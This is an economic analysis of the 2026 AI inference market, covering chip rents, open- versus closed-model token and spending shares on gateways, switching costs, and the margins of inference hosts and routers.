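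Z.ai says its direct costs rose mainly because of fees for computing services. If it pays for capacity that sits idle at night, that expense lowers its gross margin but may not be included in a cost per token measured on busy chips.

The 24.6% margin is the best guide because it comes from the company's accounts, although these were unaudited. At that margin, Z.ai's revenue was about 1.3 times its direct costs. A year earlier the margin was −0.4%, so prices moved away from cost, contrary to the simple commodity argument, though not very far. Results for the second half of 2026 will help show whether the August figures apply to the whole business. If they do, its margin should be far above 25%.

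Z.ai's accounts are also a reason to distrust the benchmark costs. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are the same size and have the same output price, and SemiAnalysis gives a serving cost of $0.024 for both. At that cost, Z.ai would have a margin of over 90% even if it sold only cached input at GLM-5.3's list price of $0.26. Z.ai's actual margin was far lower, so its real costs were probably several times higher.

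### Who collects the money from scarce chips

Prices can stay above the cost of owning chips because hosts can't get as many chips as they want. The table compares SemiAnalysis' July estimates of the hourly cost of ownership with rents later in 2026. The H100 rent is an October figure for actual deals, reported by EconoTimes. The MI355X rent is GPUTable's lowest listing, and the other rents are EconoTimes' estimates for late November.

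| Chip | Cost to own | Rent | Rent divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $1.17 | $2.74 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | $1.73 | $9.52 | 5.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | $2.26 | $10.85 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI355X | $1.50 | $4.50 | 3.0 |

Only part of the difference is a scarcity premium. SemiAnalysis' figures are for the biggest cloud companies, which buy in bulk, and smaller chip owners pay more. Rents also have to cover staff, sales and idle hours. Reported rents also vary widely. GPUTable's lowest September rent for a B200 was $3.06, less than a third of EconoTimes' November figure. But even at the lower rents, owning a chip is much cheaper than renting one. An industry expert cited in Wccftech's *Groq’s Inference Chips Are Beating NVIDIA’s Blackwell by 5x on Cost* said demand was high enough for chip owners to keep their machines fully in use. Such owners have little reason to lower their rents.

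Token prices also show the shortage directly. DeepSeek charges twice as much on weekdays during morning and afternoon working hours in Beijing. It sells the same model on the same kind of chips at night, so the higher price mostly reflects greater demand for the chips during those hours. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* lists the model at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output in real time, and at half those prices for customers who can wait up to 24 hours. In Edgeworth's terms, these sellers charge more when their rivals have no spare capacity to take their customers.

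Chip scarcity could account for more than half of the price charged by the cheapest GLM-5.3 host. The host earns $0.082 per million tokens, of which $0.024 covers the cost of owning the chips, including Nvidia's or AMD's profit. If the host rents the chips at $4.50 an hour, another $0.048 goes to their owner and the host keeps $0.01. If it owns the chips, it keeps the $0.048 as well.

But the chip shortage can't explain why some buyers pay several times as much as others for the same model. Hosts that rent chips at today's prices all face roughly the same market. The shortage raises the lowest price they can afford to charge, but it doesn't force anyone to buy from a more expensive host. If chip supply catches up, rents should fall, and the cheapest hosts should cut their prices first. Hosts that signed long leases during the shortage would then have to compete with newcomers who pay much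 less for the same chips.

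## Do buyers treat models as interchangeable?

Buyers often pay more than they need to even when several hosts sell the same model. For the price war to also reach closed models, buyers would have to treat different models as substitutes and switch when another is cheaper. Many now do this for routine work. On two large routers, open-weight models process most of the tokens, but customers still spend most of their money on closed models.

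### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue collected daily data on use and prices from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. In one September week, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the open-weight developer with the most revenue that week. Weighted by use, open models cost 84% less than closed ones.

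Quality didn't seem to explain the difference. Nagle and Yue matched the models to test scores from Artificial Analysis and to ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. On graduate-level science questions, the open models people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. In the first half of 2025, the best open model took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed one, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. After adjusting for price and scores, Nagle and Yue still found that open models got 63–88% less use. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got far more use than Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, even though Qwen3 beat it on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00.

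They then estimated what buyers could have saved:

1. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use and looked for an open model with a higher test score and a lower price.
2. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it and recalculated the bill. When several open models qualified, they tried three ways of choosing: the highest score, the lowest price, and the best score for the price.
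3. They did this separately for four benchmarks. OpenRouter's total revenue fell by 57–80%, with a median of 70.6%.
4. They multiplied 70.6% by an estimate of what the whole world spent on model access in 2025, $35.1 billion, to get $24.8 billion.

The last step is the least reliable. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated spending in the first half of 2025 at $8.6 billion, so a total of $35.1 billion would require spending to be about three times as high in the second half. If the two halves had been equal, the saving would have been about $12 billion. Nagle and Yue's two other methods produced larger estimates of the market, but all three methods depend on OpenRouter's customers being typical, and those customers account for about 1% of spending or less.

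They also estimated that if open models had disappeared and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more. The increase is small partly because few people used open models, but also because many open models had fairly cheap closed substitutes. So buyers could have saved some of the $24.8 billion by moving to a newer or smaller closed model.

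### What the benchmarks miss

The $24.8 billion is wasted only if the replacement models would have done the work equally well. Nagle and Yue compare models on one benchmark at a time, so an open model that is better at science questions can replace the closed model in someone's coding tool. They got similar savings with a coding benchmark, but it consists of contest puzzles, which are quite different from changes to a company's software. They also assume that the replacement uses the same number of tokens.

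Even a small difference in reliability can outweigh a big difference in price. A task that takes 100,000 tokens costs 20 cents at GPT-4.1's price and about 2 cents at Qwen's. Suppose fixing a failed task takes $10 of an employee's time. If Qwen fails on two more tasks in every hundred than GPT-4.1, those failures add an average of 20 cents per task, more than the 18 cents saved.

Reliability matters even more for agents. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), the average agent conversation in October 2026 had 112 turns, and agents used a tool in 80% of their requests, or about 90 tool calls per conversation. If one model made a fatal mistake in 1 of every 1,000 tool calls and another in 1 of every 100, the first would complete 91% of these conversations and the second 40%. The true gap would be smaller because agents recover from many mistakes, but a test made of single questions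 would barely detect it.

Nagle and Yue treat the $24.8 billion as the value buyers implicitly put on everything the benchmarks and prices leave out, including good reasons to pay more, such as safety or having a supplier to hold responsible, and bad ones, such as not knowing that a better model exists. They can't separate the two. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that Nagle also says the estimate doesn't deduct the cost of switching. The figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the waste than as an estimate of it.

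### Open models' share in 2026

Open models' share of tokens then rose quickly. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, publishes monthly data from its own gateway. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reported that open-weight models rose from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reported 56% for August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported more than 70% for October. Open models' share of spending rose much less and was only 14% in August.

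Those two August figures are enough to compare average prices. Closed models had the other 44% of tokens and 86% of spending, so the price of a closed token divided by the price of an open one was:

(86 / 44) ÷ (14 / 56) = 7.8

Vaughan-Nichols made the same calculation in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the earlier example of the $20 coding assistant used his result. The table applies the formula to other periods. Vercel's July figures come from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

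| Gateway and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Closed price divided by open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 6 |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% | 10 |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73% | just over 25% | about 8 |

Buyers wouldn't pay 7.8 times as much for closed models if they saw them as interchangeable with open ones. But people use the two kinds of model for different work, so the ratio doesn't measure the discount on an identical job. It also depends on the mix of tokens. On OpenRouter, the average output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token, so a model whose tokens are mostly cached input will have a low average price per token even if its list prices are ordinary.

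Open models' share of spending on OpenRouter has also grown about sixfold since Nagle and Yue collected their data, so some of the underuse they found disappeared in little over a year. OpenRouter attributes the change largely to better open models, since only a few developers had models that could work well as agents at the start of 2026. If that is right, many buyers in 2025 had a good reason to pay for closed models, one that the benchmarks didn't measure. Pressure to cut AI bills probably also helped.

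Closed models' use on OpenRouter grew even as their share fell. Between the first week of December 2025 and the last full week of November 2026, their share of tokens fell from 69% to 22%, but the total rose from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to 250 trillion. Closed models therefore went from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion, a 15-fold increase. Most of open models' growth must have been new work rather than work moved from closed models. Vercel saw the same thing in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly.

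### What a gateway's customers can show

People who sign up for a gateway usually want to be able to change models, so they are more willing to switch than most buyers. Gateway data also leaves out companies that buy directly from a closed developer, people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, and anyone who runs an open model on their own machines.

Token shares mostly reflect the biggest users, because one company with a busy agent can use more tokens than thousands of small customers combined. In June, open models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had an open model in production.

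Vercel's token shares for June and July count only four developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), and only when they serve their own models, so they understate open models' share. Vercel values all use at list prices, so its spending figures don't reflect private discounts. It also revises old data, which may be why Kitson gives April's share as 13% instead of 11%.

Large companies seem to be moving in the same direction from a lower starting point. Open models rose from 7.3% of tokens in July to 30.9% in November on the gateway that Databricks, a data software company, runs for businesses (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). The comparison covers only models that Databricks hosts itself, but it includes Qwen, Llama and other open models that Vercel's token shares leave out.

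Gateway data is better evidence of how buyers behave when switching is easy. In July, three-quarters of Vercel's larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November, most of the traffic ran on models less than two months old. An early edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found no loyalty to particular developers of open models.

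Yet Anthropic took at least 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway in every month from December 2025 to August 2026. When customers cut back on its expensive Fable 5 in August, more of them switched to Anthropic's Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 cost about half as much per token, so they could pay a lower price without changing supplier.

### How far behind the open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis' scores to calculate that, by December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, which matters to buyers who can't or won't use a Chinese model.

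The gap between open and closed models depends on the kind of work. In September, Mozilla reported Epoch AI's average lag for general ability as about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of task that models can complete, was 4.4 months, which means the best closed models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity tasks.

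Mozilla also compared individual models. On Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, Kimi K3 was half a point behind the best closed model. On a test of professional work such as reports and analyses, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders should prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap was larger when models had to find several facts in a very long text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. A company that uses models to search long contracts would notice that gap at once, but one that uses them to fix small programming errors might never see a difference.

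### When a model is good enough

An open model can be chosen for a particular job without ever catching up with the best closed model. Suppose closed models first become reliable enough to process insurance claims in January, and open models lag by four months. From May, insurers can use an open model for claims, even though closed models have improved since. Vercel describes buyers as doing roughly this, first working out what a task requires and then choosing on price among the models that can do it.

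If buyers treat models as interchangeable, closed developers have to keep finding harder tasks that customers will pay for. They were still doing so in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but two days after it appeared on Vercel's gateway, it accounted for a third of spending there on OpenAI's models. Buyers seem to use different models even within coding. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the gateway's coding tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending on coding.

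Open models aren't the only cheap choice for easier jobs. Kitson reports that OpenAI's small closed models, Luna and Nano, processed more than twice as many tokens in mid-September as Astra and Sol together, for a ninth of the spending. Tokens from Astra and Sol therefore cost at least 18 times as much, a wider gap than the 7.8-fold one between closed and open models. Meta's Muse Ember, another cheap closed model, scores 36 on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). That is slightly better than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. A task on Ember costs about a fiftieth as much as on Meta's more capable Muse Wonder.

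These models are a serious threat to anyone selling access to open weights. An OpenAI customer can cut its bill by moving simple requests to Nano, without having to approve a new supplier. OpenAI may also accept a thin margin on Nano to keep that customer buying Astra. DeepSeek's V4 Flash was still much cheaper in July, when its price per token was a sixteenth of the gateway's average and GPT-5 Nano's was a sixth. But a customer whose bill is already small may not find the extra saving worth the trouble of switching suppliers.

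Meta has released an open-weight model that competes with its own paid one. It put Muse Wonder on sale in October and published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days later. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, expects the free model to be good enough for many of the customers Meta needs for the paid one.

### What it costs to switch

A buyer that switches models has to check whether the new model's answers are good enough and change whatever it built around the old one. Vercel concludes that nothing locks a customer in, because switching models on its gateway is "a one-line change", but that is true only of the code that sends the request.

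Much of the work of switching models is in the prompts, the instructions a company sends with every request. Companies adjust these for months to suit one model. An instruction that stops one model from rambling might make another leave out important steps. Nagle told Eastwood that companies build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model, so moving to an open one may be cheaper in the long run but costly at first.

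Switching models can also break tool calls. When an agent needs to look up an order or run a program, the model writes a request in a set format and other software carries it out. A new model may fill in the fields differently, choose the wrong tool or stop too early. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, expects open models' share to keep growing but says many coding tools still have to be adapted to work with any model, according to Vaughan-Nichols.

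A company without private tests like Cursor's may not find such problems until its customers do. In a developer survey Mozilla published in September, 18% said comparing models was a challenge in using open ones, and 17% said the models weren't good enough. More named computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%). Several of these problems come from running a model yourself, and a host can take them on for a fee.

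Large companies often require security certificates and a promise that the supplier won't keep their data. Closed developers usually include these as standard, but they are harder to get from companies that host open models. Some fears about open models are mistaken. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed using an open model would reveal their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept requests to a foreign model running on the organisation's own machines.

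By a rough calculation, the companies that spend the most on closed models would recover the cost of switching soonest. Suppose moving to an open model takes two engineers one month, at $200,000 a year each, or about $33,000 in total. If the open model is 7.8 times cheaper, a company that spends $10,000 a month on a closed model would save about $8,700 a month and recover the cost in about four months. A company that spends $1,000 a month would need more than three years, and both models would be long out of date by then. This may be one reason open models have a much bigger share of tokens than of customers.

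A new project has no old prompts to rewrite, so its builder can start with an open model with little extra work. That makes it easier for open models to gain share while AI use is growing quickly. In a slower market, they would have to win over more existing users, and lower prices alone might not persuade them to switch. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) studied earlier OpenRouter data and found that when a model offers an important new ability, users move to it and don't switch back. Their employer, Andreessen Horowitz, is an investor in OpenRouter.

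### What a true commodity market would need

Buyers of AI have no equivalent of the grade on a sack of flour, which lets a baker buy from a new mill without testing every sack. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) calls model output a credence good, which means that buyers often can't judge its quality even after they receive it. For example, a manager who asks for a summary of a contract may not know that the model left out a clause. It can then be rational to buy the most expensive model for everything, to be safe.

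The first of Sarantinos's two proposed remedies is a common billing unit. Tokens don't work well because different models divide the same text into different numbers of them. He would charge for each kilobyte of output after compression with a standard program, and charge nothing for input or for the model's reasoning. This discourages padding, because if a seller adds ten copies of the same paragraph to an answer, the compressed file barely grows and the seller earns almost nothing extra. Anyone can check the bill by running the same program.

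The second remedy is an independent grader that would give models and sellers a score, such as 100, 97 or 85, and update it as the best models improve. It would write new questions for each test so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. It would also slip questions with known answers into customers' ordinary traffic, about 1 in every 2,000 requests, to catch sellers who quietly reduce quality after passing a test. Sellers could never pay for their own grade. The grader would earn money by buying model output wholesale and reselling it at a slightly higher price.

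The unit looks like the weaker half of the plan. Sarantinos treats a long input with a very short answer as an edge case, but OpenRouter found that input made up 99% of the tokens agents used in October. A company whose agent rereads a huge codebase to change one line would pay almost nothing. Sarantinos expects sellers to raise the price of output until it covers the average customer's input. Customers with short inputs would then be overcharged and could leave for a seller that still bills by the token. Their leaving would raise the price further for everyone who stayed.

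Grades could work without the new unit, though they would be hard to produce for work with no single right answer. Sarantinos suggests that the grader train its own model on experts' judgments of work such as legal memos and business advice. Even then, a grade would describe a seller's average quality and couldn't guarantee the quality of any particular memo. A company would still have to rewrite its prompts and test its tools when it switched models.

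If buyers came to trust the grades, closed developers would probably lose more than hosts would. An open model with a grade of 97 could compete directly with a closed model of the same grade, and a cautious purchasing department would have much less reason to pay extra for a well-known brand.

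## Can companies that host open-weight models keep a margin?

If open-weight models are commodities, the companies that host them should be the first to suffer. So far, the big specialist hosts are doing well. Outside estimates put gross margins at about 45% for Together AI and 50% for Fireworks AI, and investors valued Baseten at up to $30 billion in December 2026. But these companies earn much of their money by renting out chips and running models customised for individual customers, so their margins are weak evidence of how profitable it is to host an unmodified model.

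### What the hosts earn

Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten are private, so the available figures mix their own statements with outside estimates. The margins come from Sacra's *Together AI* and *Fireworks AI*. Sacra's *Baseten* estimates revenue but gives no margin. The revenue figure for Fireworks comes from the company's own announcement, cited in *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital.

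| Host | Annualised revenue | Source of revenue figure | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | $1 billion (February 2026) | Sacra's estimate | about 45% |
| Fireworks AI | $1 billion (July 2026) | Company statement | about 50% |
| Baseten | $600 million (March 2026) | Sacra's estimate | no figure |

Baseten has grown a lot since March. In June, *Announcing our Series F* said the company's revenue had risen 20-fold in a year and its inference volume 40-fold, so it was earning about half as much per unit of inference. In December, Baseten said its recurring revenue had tripled since the June fundraising (Faisal, 2026, *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation*). If revenue was still at least $600 million in June, it is now at least $1.8 billion.

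Baseten's $30 billion valuation is slightly inflated, because some investors in the December round paid a price that valued it at $26 billion (Webrazzi, *Baseten, 30 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 3 milyar dolar yatırım aldı*, 2026). Venture firms have been using such two-price rounds to push up valuations, according to Dina's *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (2026). In May, one investor complained that venture capitalists were valuing hosts on revenue and "assuming the margin doesn't matter" (Renbarger and Weber, *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status*, 2026).

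Together's 45% gross margin covers its whole business, not just token sales. Sacra estimates that token sales bring in 30–40% of revenue and chip rental brings in the rest, and it describes Together's token prices as roughly break-even. If token sales were 35% of revenue and earned no margin, chip rental would need a gross margin of 69% to bring the average up to 45%. That seems too high for a company that has historically rented many of those chips itself, so either token sales earn some margin or one of the estimates is out of date.

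Fireworks says it processes more than 25 trillion tokens a day, according to Activant Capital. At $1 billion in annual revenue, it earns about $0.11 per million tokens. With a 50% margin, roughly half of that pays for serving them. The average is far below most list prices for output tokens, presumably because most of the tokens are input.

DeepInfra, which had the lowest output price for DeepSeek V4 Pro of the eight hosts compared earlier, is much smaller. It raised $107 million in May and was processing almost five trillion tokens a week, according to Maheshwari's *The Inference Market Map*. At Fireworks' average of $0.11 per million tokens, that would bring in about $29 million a year, but this is only a guess at the scale. DeepInfra has the most to lose if plain tokens become a commodity, and it is also the host whose margin we know least about.

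### How busy a chip has to be

A host pays for its chips by the hour and usually gets paid by the token. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour, produces 2,000 tokens a second when it is busy, and earns $0.60 per million tokens. In a full hour it produces 7.2 million tokens and earns $4.32. The host breaks even if the chip is busy for this share of the time:

3 ÷ 4.32 = 69%

If better software doubles the chip's speed to 4,000 tokens a second, a full hour earns $8.64 and the break-even share falls to 35%. The table shows the gross margin at each speed.

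| Share of time busy | 2,000 tokens a second | 4,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −39% | 31% |
| 70% | 1% | 50% |
| 90% | 23% | 61% |

Fireworks has told investors that it wants to raise its margin from 50% to 60%, Sacra reports. At the faster speed in this example, a host would have to keep its chips busy 69% of the time to earn a 50% margin and 87% of the time to earn 60%. Any fee it owed the model's developer would make the 60% target harder to reach.

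Speed helps a host only while its rivals are slower. If every host doubles its speed and competition halves the price to $0.30, the chip again has to be busy 69% of the time, and customers get the whole benefit.

Keeping chips busy is hard because demand rises and falls during the day. On the day DeepSeek described, a host that rented enough servers for the peak would have used about 82% of them on average. A host can do better by serving customers in several time zones and by selling its idle hours at a discount. Together charges half price for work that can wait up to 24 hours. If the faster chip is busy 60% of the time at full price, the margin is 42%. Filling another 25% of the time with half-price work raises the margin to 52%, because the chip costs $3 an hour either way.

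Baseten's chief executive, Tuhin Srivastava, puts the company's utilisation in the mid-90s, according to Podcast Digest's *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on Custom Models, and Building the Inference Cloud*. That would be excellent if he meant that the chips were producing tokens 95% of the time. But he may have meant only that 95% of the chips were reserved for customers or their models, which would be much weaker evidence of how hard each chip was working.

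### Faster software

Hosts' best-known technical advantage is in kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out each operation. On Nvidia's H100, Together's FlashAttention-3 reached 60% of the chip's theoretical top speed on one important step, compared with 32% for Nvidia's own software. On the next generation of chips, the figures were 72% and 55%, but Nvidia soon closed the gap by adopting the same techniques, according to Activant Capital.

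Free serving software also now does much of the work that used to separate good hosts from bad ones. vLLM divides a chip's memory into small blocks so that less of it sits empty, which lets the chip serve two to four times as many tokens. SGLang saves text that several requests share, and ran up to 6.4 times faster in its creators' tests on very repetitive work. Both teams say their software runs on about 400,000 chips. The projects' founders set up companies in January 2026 and raised $150 million and $100 million, so the software should keep improving. Baseten itself builds on these programs.

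People in the industry told Activant Capital that the best private software was only about 10% faster than free software on unmodified models. By the logic of Bertrand's price war, a host with that advantage can earn a gross margin of only about 9% before rivals undercut it, because its serving cost is about 9% lower than theirs. To earn 50% from speed alone, it would have to be twice as fast as its rivals.

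Together AI's *Together Compiler* advertises up to 3.7 times higher throughput from software that uses AI agents to tune an open model in less than 24 hours. That is the best case, so the usual gain is probably smaller. If agents can do this work for Together, they should soon be able to do it for its competitors. Tri Dao, the creator of FlashAttention, expects AI to write good kernels within one or two years.

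### Models tuned for one customer

Srivastava says that 95% of the tokens Baseten serves come from custom models, mostly open-weight models trained further for a particular customer. Activant Capital gives the same figure for Fireworks. If both are right, the commodity argument applies to relatively little of the two hosts' traffic. A rival that undercuts them on Kimi still can't offer the version that another company trained on its own records.

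The 95% is a share of tokens, not revenue, and a model can count as custom after either a large training project or a quick adjustment. The people who gave the figure also want investors to see their companies as more than resellers of chips. But even a much lower figure would help explain how hosts earn a 50% margin when the cheapest sellers earn so little on plain tokens.

Hosts can very efficiently serve models customised with LoRA, the add-on technique from the "no moat" memo. Suppose 20 customers each have their own version of a model and each needs 5% of a chip's time. If each version ran on a separate chip, the host would earn $0.43 an hour per chip and pay $3 for it. If the host instead loads the original model once and switches between the 20 add-ons, it can serve all the customers from one chip and earn $8.64 an hour. In practice the host needs spare capacity for busy periods, but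 the saving is still large, and a customer running only its own version can't get it.

Private serving software also has its biggest lead over free software on custom models. The productivity company Notion cut its response time from 2 seconds to 0.35 seconds with a customised model on Fireworks, according to Fireworks' case study. A faster response is easy to notice, so Notion may care more about speed than about a small difference in price.

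Hosts also rent out dedicated chips by the hour. In February 2026, Baseten charged $6.50 an hour for an H100 and Amazon charged $3.93, according to *Baseten* (Chen, 2026). If Baseten rented the chip at Amazon's list price, its gross margin would be about 40%, and the customer would pay for the idle hours. At 4,000 tokens a second, the customer would have to keep the chip busy at least 75% of the time for this to be cheaper than paying $0.60 per million tokens. Even if it didn't save money, the customer would get a predictable speed and wouldn't have to share the chip with other customers.

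Hosts also sell reliability. Baseten spreads work across many clouds and promises to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of failure a year. At 99.9%, a hospital that uses the model for medical notes could lose access for almost nine hours a year. One of Baseten's investors says the company wins customers without being the cheapest. That fits the earlier price comparison, in which Baseten was both the fastest host and the most expensive.

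Hosts disagree about how to keep these customers. Fireworks doesn't let customers export the weights it trains for them, so a customer that leaves has to repeat the training elsewhere. Baseten lets customers take their weights and uses that as a selling point. Activant Capital expects Fireworks' approach to be more profitable in the long run. That may be true of customers who have already trained a model there, but a careful buyer will ask about export before starting and can choose Baseten instead.

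### Same weights, different service

With an unmodified model, buyers might expect the only differences between hosts to be price and speed. The answers can differ too.

Precision is one reason. A common 4-bit number format can hold only eight sizes, positive or negative: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A weight of 2.6 is therefore rounded to 3. Hosts scale small groups of weights to reduce the rounding errors, and many answers don't change, but the errors can add up over a long calculation. Together AI labels its version of GLM 5.1 as 4-bit and its version of Google's Gemma 4 as 8-bit, so buyers can see the precision they are getting. Serving a model in 4 bits doesn't always make it worse. OpenAI published gpt-oss with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format, so hosts that use that format for those weights aren't reducing the model's precision.

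Tool calls can go wrong even when a host runs the model at full precision, because the host's software has to turn the model's text into separate fields. If the model outputs the order number "00417" and the software reads it as the number 417, the agent looks up the wrong order or none at all. If the software doesn't recognise the format, it may show the tool request to the user as part of the answer and never run the tool. To the buyer, these errors look like the model's, although the host's software causes them.

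Buyers can check for both problems by sending the same requests, with the same settings, to the host and to the developer's own API, and counting failures. They need many requests to tell a real difference from luck. If 0.5% of tool calls fail at the developer and 2% fail at the host, a buyer would expect one failure at the developer and four at the host in 200 calls, which could be luck. In 2,000 calls, the buyer would expect 10 and 40, which is very unlikely to be luck. At about 90 tool calls per agent conversation, a 2% failure rate would cause nearly two failures per conversation on average.

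Open weights make a better check possible because the buyer can also run its own copy of the original model as a reference, which a buyer of a closed model can't do. Renting eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for four hours would cost about $350 at late November's prices. The buyer should repeat the test from time to time, because a host can change its software without telling anyone.

Tests like these can't show how well a host protects customers' data. Together AI's *Security event* notifies customers that some of the prompts they sent to its shared service in June and July 2026 leaked. Those customers could still have received perfect answers throughout those months. Companies with sensitive data therefore have good reason to pay more for a host they trust or for their own chips, and a host with a long record of keeping data safe can charge more.

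### Long contracts and large customers

Srivastava says hosts now have to sign three- to five-year contracts and pay 20–30% in advance to get Nvidia's newest chips from a good cloud. This helps explain why hosts with healthy margins keep raising billions of dollars. Suppose a host with $1 billion of revenue and a 50% gross margin wants to double in size. It needs another $500 million of chips a year. A four-year contract costs $2 billion, and a 25% advance payment is $500 million. That takes the host's entire gross profit for the year, so investors have to cover salaries and all other expenses.

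The contracts also put hosts at risk if chip rents fall. Suppose a host has agreed to pay $3 an hour for a chip and a newcomer can later rent the same chip for $2. If competition lowers token prices until each chip brings in $4 an hour, the newcomer's gross margin is 50% and the older host's is 25%. But rents rose in 2026, so some of the hosts' current margin may come from older, cheaper contracts.

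Losing a large customer is much more damaging when the chips are already under contract. If a customer that provides 20% of the $1 billion leaves and the host can't find another use for the chips, revenue falls to $800 million, costs stay at $500 million, and the margin drops from 50% to 37.5%. While chips are scarce, the host could probably fill or rent out the spare capacity quickly. It couldn't do so in a glut, which is also when customers have the most choice.

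Renbarger and Weber report that Fireworks has depended heavily on Cursor as a customer. Cursor can now use the chips of its new owner, SpaceX, instead. Maheshwari says that Cursor and Cognition were already running more of their own inference before SpaceX bought Cursor. Hosts may face this problem repeatedly, because their best customers are the ones that grow large enough to run their own inference.

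Srivastava says that none of Baseten's 30 largest customers has ever left and that customers spend on average about four times as much as they did a year earlier. But customers can reduce their dependence on a host without leaving it. Together, Fireworks and Baseten all list Cursor as a customer, and Fireworks and Baseten both list Notion. When growth slows, such customers can move work between hosts they already use, or threaten to.

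### Large cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google own their chips, while Baseten and Fireworks rent theirs. By the earlier estimates, an H100 costs a big cloud company $1.17 an hour to own and a host $2.74 an hour to rent. At 4,000 tokens a second and a price of $0.60 per million tokens, the cloud company breaks even if the chip is busy 14% of the time, while the host needs it to be busy 32% of the time.

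Cloud companies won't necessarily use the whole difference to undercut hosts, because using a chip to sell cheap tokens means giving up the $2.74 they could get by renting it out. So the shortage gives hosts some protection from their own suppliers, even as it raises their costs. If rents fall towards the cost of ownership, the hosts' cost disadvantage shrinks too.

The convenience of large cloud providers may be a bigger threat to the hosts' margins. A company that already keeps its data with Amazon can use an open model there on the same bill and under the same security rules. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, now runs customised versions of open models such as Qwen, so it competes for the hosts' most profitable work.

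Microsoft chose to work with a host instead. In March 2026 it added Fireworks' serving platform to its model catalogue, although the service didn't yet meet some of the security and data rules that Microsoft's customers expect. Activant Capital reasonably takes this as a sign that Fireworks' software was hard to copy. The deal also gives Fireworks access to far more customers. But Microsoft bills those customers and stores any tuned weights they bring, so it could fairly easily replace Fireworks if free software caught up.

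Some hosts are trying to become more like cloud companies. Together has opened its own data centre in Maryland, and Baseten plans to buy its own capacity. Sacra expects ownership to improve Together's margin, but owning chips would also expose the hosts to losses if newer chips made theirs obsolete.

### Routers

A router can do more to start a price war than any host, because it can send each request to the cheapest seller without the customer comparing prices. On OpenRouter, the cheapest offer for GLM-5.3 got almost a third of the model's tokens. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* advises customers to keep their model, host and router independent of each other so that they can swap in a new open model within minutes, but this also lets them replace Together almost as easily.

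Routers have much less power over custom models. OpenRouter doesn't carry them, according to Activant Capital. If the 95% figures are right, nearly all of Baseten's and Fireworks' work is on custom models, so OpenRouter can't redirect those customers to other hosts. DeepInfra and the many small hosts that mainly sell standard models are far more exposed to routers.

The router's own margins are thin. If customers spend $1 billion a year on credits, a 5.5% fee brings in $55 million. Card payments typically cost the seller about 3%, or roughly $30 million, which leaves $25 million for staff, other costs and profit. The router doesn't have to buy chips, so it can make a profit on a small fee if it handles enough spending.

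OpenRouter can't raise its fee very far, though, because a customer that spends $10 million a year on tokens already pays it $550,000, enough to hire two or three engineers and connect to the hosts directly. Free software makes that easier. LiteLLM has always been open source, and its competitor Portkey released its whole gateway under an open-source licence in March 2026. Maheshwari expects most companies in this part of the market to merge or disappear within 18 months, and thinks OpenRouter has the best chance because closed developers are unlikely to sell their rivals' models. Card processing costs use up more than half of OpenRouter's fee, and Stripe should be able to process its payments more cheaply than an independent router could.

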